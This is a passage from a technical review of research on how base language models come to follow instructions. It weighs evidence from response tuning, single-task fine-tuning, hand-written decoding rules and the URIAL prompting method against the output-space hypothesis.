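The gap averages 0.29 points for helpfulness but only 0.11 for factuality, and three of the four response-tuned models on Dolly score slightly higher for factuality than their instruction-tuned counterparts. So the response-tuned models seem to be about as accurate, but they give less useful answers. This is what one would expect if the facts come from pre-training and the missing instructions affect how well an answer fits the request. The evidence is only suggestive, because a judge model can give a confident mistake a high mark for factuality.

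For all four base models, response tuning on Alpaca gives a higher overall score than instruction tuning on either Dolly or LIMA. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores are 4.00 for Alpaca's responses alone, 3.88 for LIMA with instructions and 3.54 for Dolly with instructions. On this measure, the choice of responses matters more than whether the model is also trained on the instructions, which is close to the output-space hypothesis.

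This pattern may reflect a bias in GPT-4 toward its own style, since GPT-4 both wrote the Alpaca responses and judged the answers. It may also reflect dataset size, since Alpaca is by far the largest dataset. The student raters did not reproduce the pattern consistently. They accepted 95% of answers from the Mistral model response-tuned on Alpaca, and 96% from each of those instruction-tuned on Dolly and LIMA.

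### Knowledge and reasoning tests

An and colleagues tested whether response tuning damages the model's knowledge by running six benchmarks with checkable answers. These include MMLU, a large set of exam questions; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and tests of science knowledge, common sense and physical reasoning.

Response tuning and instruction tuning have the same mean score across the twelve pairs, 53.7%, and the response-tuned model is ahead in eight of them. The gap within a pair can be large and can favor either method. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca scores 43.6% with response tuning and 51.0% with instruction tuning, while Gemma-2-9B trained on Dolly scores 60.8% and 52.4%. Because these differences change sign from one model to the next, they look more like variation between training runs than an effect of the instructions.

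The benchmarks are a poor measure of how good an assistant is, so this is weak evidence for parity, even though it appears to meet one of the conditions. For all four base models, the untuned version has the best average. Llama-3.1-8B scores 59.9% before any tuning, higher than any of its six tuned versions, although the students accepted only 5% of its answers to ordinary requests. The benchmarks do show that response tuning slightly lowers a model's measured ability, by about as much as instruction tuning does.

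A better test of parity would need checkable answers that depend on the details of the request. An and colleagues ran one such test, using requests with several separate conditions, and the response-tuned models did worse.

### Larger models

If response tuning works by bringing out what the base model has already learned about requests and responses, a better base model should lose less from being trained only on responses. An and colleagues conclude that it does, after comparing Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B on results averaged over three datasets. With response tuning, the share of acceptable answers is 84% for the 2B model and 90% for the 9B model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the response-tuned model's win rate against the instruction-tuned version of the same base model is 37.6% for 2B and 40.0% for 9B.

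The larger model is certainly the better assistant, but the instruction-tuned version improves with size as well. The hypothesis makes a prediction about the gap between the two, and here the evidence is thin:

| Gap between instruction tuning and response tuning | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from a 50% win rate | 12.4 points | 10.0 points |
| Difference in acceptable answers | 6 to 7 points | 6 to 7 points |
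| Difference in overall JustEval score | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Only the win-rate gap is narrower for the larger model, and the narrowing could well be noise, since the averages come from three datasets with no repeated runs. The gap in the students' ratings is about the same at both sizes, and the JustEval gap is slightly wider at the larger one.

Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because Gemma-2-9B has more than four times as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B and was also trained on four times as much text (eight trillion tokens rather than two trillion). An and colleagues attribute the improvement to both size and more extensive pre-training. The distinction matters for the hypothesis because a model that had read more question-and-answer threads might rank responses better without being larger. Separating the two effects would require comparing models of different sizes trained on the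 same text, or versions of one model saved at different points during pre-training.

### What a near tie with a twin is worth

The two studies agree quite well. Hewitt and colleagues found win rates of 43% to 44% for two base models, and An and colleagues found averages of 38% and 40% for two others. They worked at the same time, with different training methods and slightly different chat formats. The repeated shortfall from 50% rules out parity, and random errors by the judge may make it look smaller than it is. An and colleagues accept that response tuning performs less well, and they present it as a way to test a hypothesis, not as a recommended way to build an assistant.

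These results are weak evidence about assistants in use, because the instruction-tuned twin is a weak opponent. Suppose the twin beat GPT-4 Turbo 5.9% of the time, as Alpaca 7B does on the public leaderboard. If the odds combine as they do in chess ratings, a model that wins 43.3% of its comparisons with the twin would beat GPT-4 Turbo about 4.6% of the time. Both models nearly always lose to a strong opponent, so the difference between response tuning and instruction tuning almost disappears.

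JustEval allows a rough comparison with an assistant that people used. Llama-3.1-8B, response-tuned on Alpaca, scores 4.22 for helpfulness, below both Vicuna-7B, which scores 4.43 despite its older and weaker base model, and the 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 4.86. The judge may have changed since Lin and colleagues tested those two models, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but nothing here suggests that the response-tuned model could compete with a commercial assistant even of that period.

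The win rates and ratings also don't cover conversations, because AlpacaEval and JustEval test single answers to single requests. In a real exchange, the user might ask for a tiramisu recipe, then for a version without alcohol, then for the shopping list, and each answer has to fit everything that came before. A response-tuned model's fine-tuning data contains no user turns, and therefore no follow-up requests. The model might still handle them, since its pre-training data includes plenty of dialogue, or small misreadings might accumulate from turn to turn.

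The closest test to a conversation in either study is GSM8K, which presents eight solved problems as earlier turns of a chat before posing the ninth. The response-tuned models do no worse there than their twins on average. But the problems are unrelated, so a model can solve the ninth while ignoring everything about the first eight except their format. A proper test would need turns that depend on earlier ones, and a twin trained on conversations of more than one exchange. If the twin had trained only on single exchanges, a tie in a long conversation might only mean that both models had failed to follow it.

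The six base models in the two papers' main experiments and controls have two to nine billion parameters. An and colleagues published their final version in November 2025, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) cites both lines of work, but a brief search found no independent replication from 2025 or 2026 and no test on a larger model. It is therefore unknown whether the shortfall persists in models as large as those behind current assistants.

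## Experiments that change which responses are trained on

Response tuning comes close to instruction tuning when the responses are good answers to varied requests. If almost any other text worked as well, it would be hard to credit this result to the right response distribution. Researchers have tested this by training on rewritten answers, news reports, continuations of web pages, and collections of poems or chess games. One experiment used a few hand-written rules and no training.

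### Better-written answers

The mildest change keeps the answers and improves the writing. An and colleagues had an assistant model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rewrite the responses in Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA to be clearer, better organised and friendlier. They trained each of their four base models on the original responses and on the rewritten ones, both with and without the instructions, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting models. The table shows the win rate of the model trained on rewritten responses, averaged over the four base models.

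| Dataset | Responses only | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 49.8% | 54.5% |
| Dolly | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| LIMA | 60.4% | 62.4% |

Rewriting helped a lot on Dolly, somewhat less on LIMA, and hardly at all on Alpaca. An and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's responses had little room for improvement because GPT-4 wrote them. A bias in GPT-4 towards its own style could also explain the small gain on Alpaca.

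When An and colleagues left out the instructions, the two Gemma models lost 10 to 12 points on average. The gains on Dolly and LIMA are at least that large, so the choice of responses mattered at least as much as the instructions, as it did for the JustEval ratings.

The procedure could have favored response tuning, because the rewriting model saw each request along with the response and sometimes added information from the request to the response. For example, LIMA's answer to a question about why airlines dim the cabin lights begins "This is for safety reasons." The rewritten version begins by describing how the lights go down during takeoff and landing, so a response-tuned model could infer the question. But this probably didn't cause much of the improvement, because response tuning didn't gain clearly more than instruction tuning.

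These results don't show how wrong a response distribution can be before instruction following disappears, because the models trained on the original responses already followed instructions.

### Text that answers nobody

An and colleagues went further by training on text that isn't an answer to anything. They took 1,000 news articles, had GPT-4o extract and edit a passage from each, and response-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on those passages. One passage describes a survey about employees posting company news on social media, and another describes a small sculpture in Edinburgh.

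The model trained on these passages scored 3.24 overall on JustEval, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model, 3.39 for the one trained on Dolly's responses and 3.70 for the one trained on LIMA's. It scored nearly as high as the model trained on Dolly's responses, all of which people had written as answers. When asked how bees make honey, it explained the process in a short paragraph, much like a news item.

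However, GPT-4o, itself an assistant, wrote the final wording of the newspaper passages. It was told to remove headings and disclaimers, make the text more readable and adjust the tone to a "friendly and conversational assistant style". The experiment therefore shows that the training text doesn't have to answer a request, but it leaves open whether the text has to sound like an assistant. Training on the unedited passages would have helped to answer that question, but An and colleagues report no such comparison.

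Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, ran a similar experiment that does include this kind of control. They took 80,000 web texts, cut each one somewhere in its middle half, and had an assistant model write a new ending. They fine-tuned base models with the first part as the input and the new ending as the response. In the control, they trained the model on the original web text.

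They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10.

| Base model | Untuned | Original web text | Endings by GPT-4 Turbo | Official assistant version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.88 | 3.82 | 5.12 | 6.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.73 | 3.57 | 7.29 | 6.84 |

Training on the original web text did not help, while training on GPT-4 Turbo's endings raised both models' scores considerably. The much larger Llama-3-70B also improved with GPT-4 Turbo's endings, from 2.71 to 8.18, close to the 8.63 of its official assistant version, although Xie and colleagues did not run the web-text control at that size.

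The models see the first part of each text, so this is not response tuning. But the pairs teach them to continue the user's text, which is the mistake a base model makes when someone asks for a recipe. The training command specifies a plain template, so the models apparently didn't see chat tags until the test. They still learned to answer questions.

The endings could have contained instructions, so Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o check them. It flagged 0.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's endings as instructional, about the same as the 0.5% it flagged among articles that should have contained no instructions. With 1,000 training examples, removing everything that GPT-4o flagged as instructional or conversational changed Mistral's score only from 6.28 to 6.26. GPT-4 Turbo also sometimes summarised the text or guessed what the user wanted instead of continuing the text. Xie and colleagues identified about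 7,000 likely cases by their capital first letters, and removing them made no difference either. That filter is crude because it kept any ending whose original also began with a capital, but contamination is unlikely to explain an improvement of this size.

GPT-4 may also have given higher scores to responses written in its own style. To check this, Xie and colleagues had three Claude models write endings. With 1,000 examples, Mistral scored between 6.12 and 6.30 whether the endings came from Claude or GPT-4. The results for Llama-3-8B were less consistent. It scored 5.50 untuned and between 5.51 and 6.16 after training on 10,000 endings by Claude models.

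They also ran IFEval, which tests whether responses meet requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Llama-3-8B trained on 300,000 endings scored 36%, while the official assistant version scored 76%. Yet the model trained on endings did better than the official version on a set of difficult user questions judged by GPT-4 Turbo, so the judge's preference was a poor guide to whether the models met exact requirements. The same base model scored 39% after training on 300,000 conversations with instructions, so much of the official version's advantage probably comes from something other than seeing instructions.

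The news and web-text experiments suggest that the training text does not have to be a reply to anyone, but that it helps a great deal if an assistant wrote it. Ordinary web text probably has no effect because a base model already gives such text a high probability, so further training on it barely changes what the model writes. The results also fit Marks and colleagues' account, in which training on an assistant's prose makes an assistant-like character more probable in general. Xie and colleagues say that the mechanism is unclear.

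### Training on a single task

In all of those experiments, the training text was at least fluent explanatory prose. Hewitt and colleagues tried outputs that would be bad responses to most requests. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on five narrow datasets, one at a time:

- 374 short requests for Python code, with the code (MBPP)
- 1,000 school arithmetic problems, with worked solutions (GSM)
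- 571 requests for a poem with a given title, with the poem
- 1,000 names of dishes, with the recipe
- 1,000 pairs of chess players' ratings, with the moves of a game between them

Hewitt and colleagues reasoned that if a model has to learn what good and varied responses look like, training on one narrow kind of output should not make it follow instructions in general. They expected a model trained this way either to perform its one task whatever the request or to produce unpredictable, low-quality text. The table shows how often each model beat an instruction-tuned version of the same base model on AlpacaEval, averaged over five training runs.

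| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Arithmetic | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Four of the five datasets produced models above the 10% that Hewitt and colleagues associate with reasonable responses, though OLMo trained on Python was barely above it. When asked for something other than a poem, a model trained only to write poems usually responds with prose about the right subject. Both models trained on the fifth dataset, chess, did about as well as the untuned models, and nearly everything they wrote was a game of chess.

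The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for Llama trained on poems, but in the results that is the figure for Llama trained on arithmetic. The difference between the two scores is too small to matter.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that one reason chess failed is that the start of a game is so predictable. Most games in the data begin with one of very few moves, so the model could learn to begin with "1. e4" almost regardless of the input, and after that the only sensible continuation is more chess. Recipes also start predictably, since every one begins with a hyphen. The recipe-trained model began its answer about the names of US states with a hyphen, but a hyphen can begin a list of anything, and the model went on to give a fairly coherent answer.

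Chess is also the only one of the five datasets whose inputs aren't requests, questions or titles in ordinary English. Single-task fine-tuning trains on pairs of inputs and responses, so a model that sees "Write a poem called The Phoenix and the Turtle" followed by the poem could learn to fulfil what the user's turn asks for, and then do the same with requests for recipes. It couldn't learn this from inputs that consist of two chess ratings. The four successful datasets may have succeeded because of what the model learned from them about requests, even though their outputs were odd.

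Hewitt and colleagues chose the number of passes through the data using validation instructions that cover general requests, as they did for response tuning. This choice also helps the single-task models follow general instructions. Someone who wanted a good poetry model would choose by the quality of the poems and might train for longer, which could make the model less likely to write anything else. The results show that a model can still follow general instructions after narrow training, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

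### When the trained style appears

Hewitt and colleagues then looked at when the arithmetic-trained model writes like its training data. They represented instructions and responses as vectors with an embedding model, which places texts with similar content close together. For each LIMA instruction, they measured its similarity to the arithmetic problems and how much closer the model's response was to the worked solutions than to LIMA's ordinary responses.

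When an instruction closely resembled a school arithmetic problem, the model used the layout and notation of the training solutions. On most other instructions it wrote ordinary prose. However, every training solution ends with four hash signs and the numerical answer, and the model often added something like "####1" to answers that had nothing to do with numbers.

The similarity scores alone are weak evidence, because any competent model writes more mathematics when asked a mathematical question. Plotting the same scores for the instruction-tuned model would show how much of the trend comes from the subject matter. The notation is stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to use it without the training. Hewitt and colleagues report this analysis only for arithmetic, and describe the pattern without fitting a threshold.

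The hash signs, the recipe hyphen and the chess openings suggest that a model most readily carries over features that are the same, or nearly the same, in every training output. This explanation is incomplete, because all the poems are in verse and the poetry-trained model still doesn't answer ordinary questions in verse.

Hewitt and colleagues advise anyone who adapts a base model for a single task to test it for safety as they would a general chatbot, because people may be able to use it as one.

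### Three rules and no training

If such different kinds of training all produce instruction following, the change that a base model needs may be simple. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues wrote the change by hand. At each step, their adapter combines the base model's probability for the next token w with a probability from a set of rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here x is all the text so far, including the instruction, and Z(x) normalises the result as before. The rules give each token a score, and its probability under the rules is proportional to e raised to that score. A score of 1 therefore multiplies a token's probability by about 2.7, and a score of −4 divides it by about 55, relative to a token with no score.

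| Rule | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End the response | End-of-sequence token | 15 × (response length) / 250 |
| 2. Change 15 tokens everywhere | Angle brackets and vertical bar | −4 |
| | "I" | −5 |
| | "We" and "What" | −3 |
| | "should" | −6 |
| | List and heading symbols, line break, exclamation mark | +1 |
| 3. Avoid repetition | Tokens already used | −1.5 |

The first rule counters base models' tendency to keep writing after an answer is complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, a base model has just finished a good answer and gives the end token a probability of 0.2%, while the most probable other token has 60%. If the answer is 50 tokens long, the rule multiplies the end token's weight by 20, to 4%, and the model continues. If the answer is 100 tokens long, the multiplier is about 400, which raises the end token's weight to over 80%, above the other token's 60%, and the model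 stops.

The second rule makes the model less likely to write new chat tags, which begin with an angle bracket, or to open with a phrase like "I don't know". Hewitt and colleagues added the third rule because base models often wrote one reasonable sentence and then variations on it.

With all three rules, the untrained Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned version. Removing any one of them lowered the win rate considerably:

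- Without the end-of-response rule, it was 10.4%.
- Without the repetition rule, it was 14.3%.
- Without the changes to 15 tokens, it was 16.3%.

The adapter's responses vary in quality. It explained kickball well to a user whose sister wanted to play. When asked for actors who started their careers on Broadway, it introduced its answer as a list of actors but listed musicals. When asked how US states got their names, it described the size and population of the United States. Hewitt and colleagues chose these examples without looking for good or bad ones, and say only the kickball answer is really good.

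### A repetition rule that depends on the instruction

Hewitt and colleagues describe the third rule as a penalty on words already used in the response. In the code printed with the paper, the penalty starts counting just after the user tag, so it covers the words of the instruction as well. (The code and the paper's list of scores also disagree about "What", which has −5 in one and −3 in the other.)

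If they ran this code, the adapter depends on the request, so its success no longer cleanly shows that the same change works for every request. For example, after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", the rule makes "Give" less than a quarter as probable relative to unused words. This discourages the model from continuing with "Give me a recipe for cake".

But the rule also lowers the probability of some words that a fitting response would need, such as "tiramisu" in a tiramisu recipe. It contains no information about which response fits a request, so the base model still has to match the response to the request.

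Without the repetition rule, the model still won 14.3% of its comparisons, six times the untuned model's 2.4%. The other two rules do not depend on the instruction, so a change that is identical for every request is enough to make a base model follow instructions to some extent. Adding the repetition rule raised the win rate to 24.4%, but it is uncertain how much of that rise came from avoiding repetition within the response and how much from avoiding the words of the request.

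The hand-written rules also contain information about this model's mistakes, because Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the scores by trying them on their validation instructions. The adapter shows only that a simple change can work, and they doubt that single-task fine-tuning teaches a model these particular rules.

### Whether the distribution has to be right

These results allow two different conclusions about the output-space hypothesis. A defender can say that a rough shift in the model's outputs is enough, and that training on good responses is an especially effective way to produce one. A critic can say that if training on poems or banning angle brackets also works, the right response distribution was never the important part, and its apparent benefit comes from stopping the base model's worst habits.

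Two results suggest that more matters than a rough shift in the outputs. Response-tuned Llama has a win rate of 43.3%, about 19 points higher than the rules and the best single-task model, and that gap is many times the variation between runs. Training on chess shifts the outputs a lot but produces no instruction following.

But the critic has a good point about how much credit is due. As before, the table converts Llama's win rates into chess ratings. It also gives the share of the gap between the base model and the instruction-tuned model that each method closes.

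| Method | Win rate | Rating gap to instruction tuning | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 2.4% | 644 | 0% |
| Rules that ignore the instruction | 14.3% | 311 | 52% |
| Poems with their titles | 22.9% | 211 | 67% |
| All three rules | 24.4% | 197 | 69% |
| LIMA responses only | 43.3% | 47 | 93% |

The three rules cover 69% of the distance without any examples of good responses. A much cruder distribution can therefore produce most of the change that the hypothesis attributes to the right one. The right responses add the next 150 points, and the instructions add the last 47. This supports the narrower claim that, once a model has stopped running on and repeating itself, good responses account for about three quarters of the remaining improvement.

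Even those 150 points may not mainly reflect relevance. An and colleagues used response tuning throughout, and when they rewrote the responses for clarity and tone, the win rates were equivalent to about 70 rating points on LIMA and 120 on Dolly. Their base models were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the results suggest that a judge could prefer the response-tuned model to the poetry-trained one largely because it writes like an assistant.

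The comparison with poems favors the hypothesis in one respect. The response-tuned model, trained on good responses without requests, was much better than the poetry-trained model, which was trained on requests paired with unsuitable responses. But the poem requests were nearly identical, so the model could have learned little from them about how responses should vary with the request.

Training on a wrong distribution can also produce win rates above 24%. OLMo reached 30.3% after training on arithmetic, whose solutions are short explanations in plain English and so resemble an assistant's responses more than chess moves do. Distributions can be more or less right, and nobody has measured how win rates change as training outputs gradually become less like good responses.

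Win rates also don't show how a model still fails. A model could win 24% of its comparisons by giving adequate but dull answers to everything, or by answering a quarter of the requests well and the rest badly. The defender needs something like the first possibility to be true. An and colleagues' student raters could have told the two apart, but Hewitt and colleagues used only a judge model. The few examples they printed look more like a mixture of the two.

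The most useful missing experiment would be to train a model on the poems with their titles and the requests removed. If the model still answered general questions, the pairing of requests with poems could not be the reason that single-task fine-tuning works, and the critic's case would be much stronger. If it wrote poems in response to everything, then single-task fine-tuning depends on the requests in the training data, and its success would be little evidence about whether response tuning needs the right responses.

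## Evidence from base models whose weights are left unchanged

Training on responses alone could improve a model's ability to match responses to requests as a side effect, because it changes the parameters the model uses to do this. If a base model shows this ability while its weights are left unchanged, the ability comes from pre-training or from the prompt, and readers can check what the prompt contains. The experiment with three hand-written rules was of this kind. Others measure the probabilities a base model gives to prewritten responses, compare its choice of tokens with an assistant's, or put examples in its prompt.

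### Ranking ready-made responses

The argument for response tuning needs a base model that ranks fitting responses above unfitting ones, even if it would write neither. Hewitt and colleagues tested this on the Alpaca training set. They drew two instruction-response pairs at random and checked whether

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ belongs to the other instruction. Guessing would succeed half the time.

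| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned on LIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

The instruction-tuned models win more than 95% of their AlpacaEval comparisons with the base models, yet they do no better on this test, and the instruction-tuned Llama does slightly worse than its base model. The output-space hypothesis predicts this, because it holds that the base model can already match responses to requests. But the test could also give this result if it were too crude to detect what the models learned from instruction tuning.

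One reason to think the test is crude is that two random Alpaca instructions are nearly always about different things, so a model can pass by matching topics. The word "tiramisu" raises the probability a base model gives to "mascarpone", whether the surrounding text is a request, a menu or a diary entry. The model would therefore rank a tiramisu recipe above a biography of Napoleon even if it did not treat the instruction as a request.

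Raw probabilities also favour short responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every additional token lowers it. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.5 in a fitting response and 0.3 in an unrelated one. If the fitting response is 100 tokens long and the unrelated one is 50, the unrelated response is about 9,000 times as probable.

Topic matching inflates the scores, while length probably lowers them. The matching response is the shorter one in half the pairs, so when the model chooses by length alone, it is right half the time. If the base Llama model did this in 39% of the pairs and got all the others right, it would score about 80%, so all of its mistakes could be due to length.

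Some of them probably are, because a model that really gave one random response in five a higher probability than the right answer would make a terrible assistant. After response tuning it would have thousands of unrelated good responses to choose from, and at least one would usually be more probable than the right answer. But response-tuned models mostly stay on the subject. They also write one token at a time, so they never compare a long recipe with a one-line reply to a different question.

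### A stricter test

A better test would use candidates on the same topic and would score each one by

log p(y | x) − log p(y)

This is how much the request x raises the log probability of the response y. Both terms are sums over the same tokens, so most of the penalty for length cancels.

The score is also closer to what the hypothesis is about. Taking logarithms of the formula for idealised response tuning gives

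log q(y | x) = log q(y) + [log p(y | x) − log p(y)] − log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the response distribution learned through tuning, and the last term is the same for every candidate. The base model affects the choice only through the term in brackets.

For example, suppose someone asks for a tiramisu recipe without eggs. The log probabilities in this table are invented.

| Candidate | With the request | Without it | Difference |
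|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe without eggs | −150 | −210 | 60 |
| A recipe with four eggs | −140 | −195 | 55 |
| A short history of tiramisu | −120 | −160 | 40 |
| "Tiramisu is a popular Italian dessert." | −15 | −30 | 15 |

The single sentence ranks first by raw probability, and the right recipe ranks last. When the candidates are ranked by the difference, the right recipe comes first, but only slightly ahead of the one with four eggs. All four candidates would probably score higher than a biography of Napoleon, so the original test could not distinguish between them.

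The correction isn't perfect. A long response has more room to reflect the request, so the candidates should be of similar length. It is also unclear how to measure p(y), because a base model may behave oddly when the user's turn is empty. Using two requests and the right answer to each avoids the second difficulty. If x₁ asks for tiramisu with eggs and x₂ for tiramisu without them, the model passes when

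log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y₂ | x₂) > log p(y₁ | x₂) + log p(y₂ | x₁)

Each response appears once on each side, so its length and its general probability cancel exactly.

Neither response-tuning paper includes a test like this. If base models passed it about as often as instruction-tuned ones, that would be much better evidence for the hypothesis than the existing figures. If base models were near chance on small differences between requests and instruction-tuned models were well above it, that would mean instruction tuning teaches part of the mapping from requests to responses. The second result would also help explain why response-tuned models miss details, such as which street food is the most iconic.

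### Where a base model and an assistant choose different tokens

Lin and colleagues compared base models with finished assistants token by token. They gave an assistant a request and had it write an answer by always choosing the most probable next token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

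Over 1,000 requests, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and the assistant's token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. Lin and colleagues studied three pairs of models with about seven billion parameters: Llama-2 and its official chat version, Llama-2 and Vicuna, and Mistral and its official instruction-tuned version. They found that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted in each pair.

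The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Hello", "Thank", "Here", "However", "sorry" and "cannot". Factual words were mostly unshifted. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model's predictions matched the assistant's for the name of the breed and most of the details about its size. The two models also differed more at the start of an answer than later. After roughly the first five tokens, the assistant's token was on average among the base model's five most likely.

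Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment largely changes a model's style, and that its knowledge comes from pre-training. Their evidence for the second claim is strong, because if a base model ranks "Chihuahua" first at the right point in an answer, it did not need fine-tuning to learn that fact.

The figure of 77.7% is weaker evidence about following requests. At that rate, a 200-token answer contains about 45 tokens that the base model would not have chosen. The base model is also given the assistant's answer up to each position. After "Thank you for asking! The", it only has to continue an existing answer, which base models do well, but it might never have begun one on its own. This may also explain why disagreement declines over the course of an answer, since the base model is given more of the assistant's text at later positions.

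Many tokens are also easy for any competent model of English to predict, such as the second half of a long word or the "of" in "in front of". A natural control would repeat the measurement on fluent text that answers a different request. If agreement were still 70%, the request would explain little of the 77.7%.

Style and content are hard to separate at the level of tokens. "Sorry" is a polite word, but an answer that opens with it is usually a refusal. A model that begins with "Sorry" after a request for a bomb recipe and with "Here" after a request for a tiramisu recipe has to tell the two requests apart, and calling both tokens stylistic leaves out that judgement.

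Hewitt and colleagues make a related point with an analogy to chess. A weak chess engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which of its other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. Even a few changes can take a lot of skill to choose. Suppose someone asks for a tiramisu recipe without eggs, and a base model would write one with four. Correcting it might take only a dozen tokens, but those tokens would matter most to the user.

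The hand-written rules show that a simple change is enough to make Llama-2-7B behave somewhat like a helpful assistant. We don't know how complicated the rest of the change is, and we can't find out by counting tokens.

### Three examples and a preamble

If an assistant and its base model agree on most tokens once an answer is under way, a good prompt might be enough to get the base model's answer started. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment). It relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without its weights changing. The prompt opens with a general preamble describing a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three example requests with their answers. The user's request comes last, under the same heading as the earlier ones, and the model continues the text from there.

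Lin and colleagues wrote their example answers in the style of ChatGPT. Each first engages with the request and gives some background, then lists detailed points and ends with a friendly summary that includes any safety warnings. Ordinary example answers are often plain, and one about renewable energy might just list "solar energy, wind energy" and so on. One of the three requests asks the model to play a detective who must get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The examples stay the same whatever the user asks, so they can hardly supply knowledge about the request.

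On JustEval, Lin and colleagues found that base models prompted this way matched or outperformed some official assistants. Mistral-7B with URIAL did better than its instruction-tuned version, and Llama-2-70B with URIAL did better than its chat version, which had been trained with reinforcement learning as well as instruction tuning. The assistants dated from 2023, and JustEval's scale does not separate good models well, but three examples in a prompt are a very small intervention.

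URIAL did not close the gap for a smaller model, Llama-2-7B. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) used JustEval's rating prompt to compare three versions of this model on two sets of open-ended questions. ConflictingQA has 434 questions on disputed subjects, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth. The other set is 50 questions from LIMA, such as requests for advice on managing time, that have several good answers.

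| Questions | Measure | Base, question only | Base with URIAL | Official chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA | Helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
| | Clarity | 3.29 | 4.72 | 4.94 |
| | Depth | 1.49 | 3.18 | 4.48 |
| | Length in words | 37 | 203 | 412 |
| LIMA questions | Helpfulness | 3.08 | 4.34 | 4.94 |
| | Clarity | 3.80 | 4.88 | 5.00 |
| | Depth | 2.36 | 3.46 | 4.72 |
| | Length in words | 149 | 261 | 552 |

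The prompt closes about 70% of the gap in helpfulness on both sets and nearly 90% of the gap in clarity, but only about half of the gap in depth. The chat version's answers are twice as long and the ratings aren't corrected for length, so part of the remaining difference may come from GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

The comparison model here, the chat version of Llama-2-7B, had gone through full instruction tuning and preference training. It is a stronger model than the one in the response-tuning experiments, which was the same base model trained on one modest dataset. A fixed prompt still closed most of the base model's gap in helpfulness, which is good evidence that a base model can already do most of what earns a high score on JustEval.

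URIAL's result is weaker evidence for the output-space hypothesis, because its examples are complete exchanges. They show the model both what good answers look like and that each answer responds to the request above it. Three examples are far too few to teach a model which response fits which request, but they are enough to prompt it to use what it already knows about matching them.

### Recovering an assistant's answers from its base model

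Lake and colleagues also asked whether alignment removes anything useful. They found, as earlier work had, that assistants give less varied answers than base models when asked the same question repeatedly. On ConflictingQA, the overlap in vocabulary between repeated answers to one question was 0.17 for the base model, 0.23 with URIAL and 0.36 for the chat version, on a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical sets of words).

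They attribute most of the loss to two harmless causes. First, the chat version leaves out junk, such as a block of raw data where an answer should be. They drew five samples from the base model for each of the chat version's answers and had GPT-4 judge how much of each sample the chat answer covered. The samples with the most uncovered material tended to be the least helpful.

Second, the chat version combines in one answer what the base model spreads over several. When asked a disputed yes-or-no question, the base model mostly took one side, and might take the other on the next attempt. The chat version presented both sides much more often. The paper's title describes this as a change from distributional pluralism, where the range of views appears across a model's samples, to Overton pluralism, where it appears within one answer.

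These findings fit the idea that alignment selects from what the base model can already write, but they complicate it. The base model seldom produces answers that set out both sides of a dispute, so training has to make a rare kind of answer common. This is a larger change than removing the bad answers and keeping the rest in their old proportions. The formula for idealised response tuning can accommodate it by giving such answers a very large weight, as long as the base model already gives them some probability.

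To find out whether it does, Lake and colleagues tried to make base models reproduce their assistants' answers. They treated the assistant as a teacher and the prompted base model as a student, and tried several kinds of prompt:

- the URIAL examples with answers written by people
- the same example requests with answers written by the assistant
- requests drawn at random from the test questions, with the assistant's answers
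- the test questions most similar to the current one, with the assistant's answers

Lake and colleagues also added hints about the content of the answer. With both examples and hints, the Llama 2 and Mistral base models gave answers that were as similar to an assistant's as the assistant's own answers were to each other. They conclude that current alignment methods capture the useful part of a base model's behaviour without extending it.

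How much this proves depends on the hints. If a prompt contained the assistant's whole answer and an instruction to repeat it, the base model's success would prove nothing. Lake and colleagues' hints are much vaguer, but they still reveal some of what the assistant's answer included. For example, if a user asks for three Japanese street foods and the hint mentions takoyaki, the base model no longer has to choose takoyaki itself.

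The experiment therefore shows that the base model can produce the assistant's answers. For the hypothesis to hold, the base model must also already favour the fitting answer over other good ones, because response tuning gives it no hints at test time. The ranking test is meant to check this, but a stricter version is still needed.

### Examples with the requests removed

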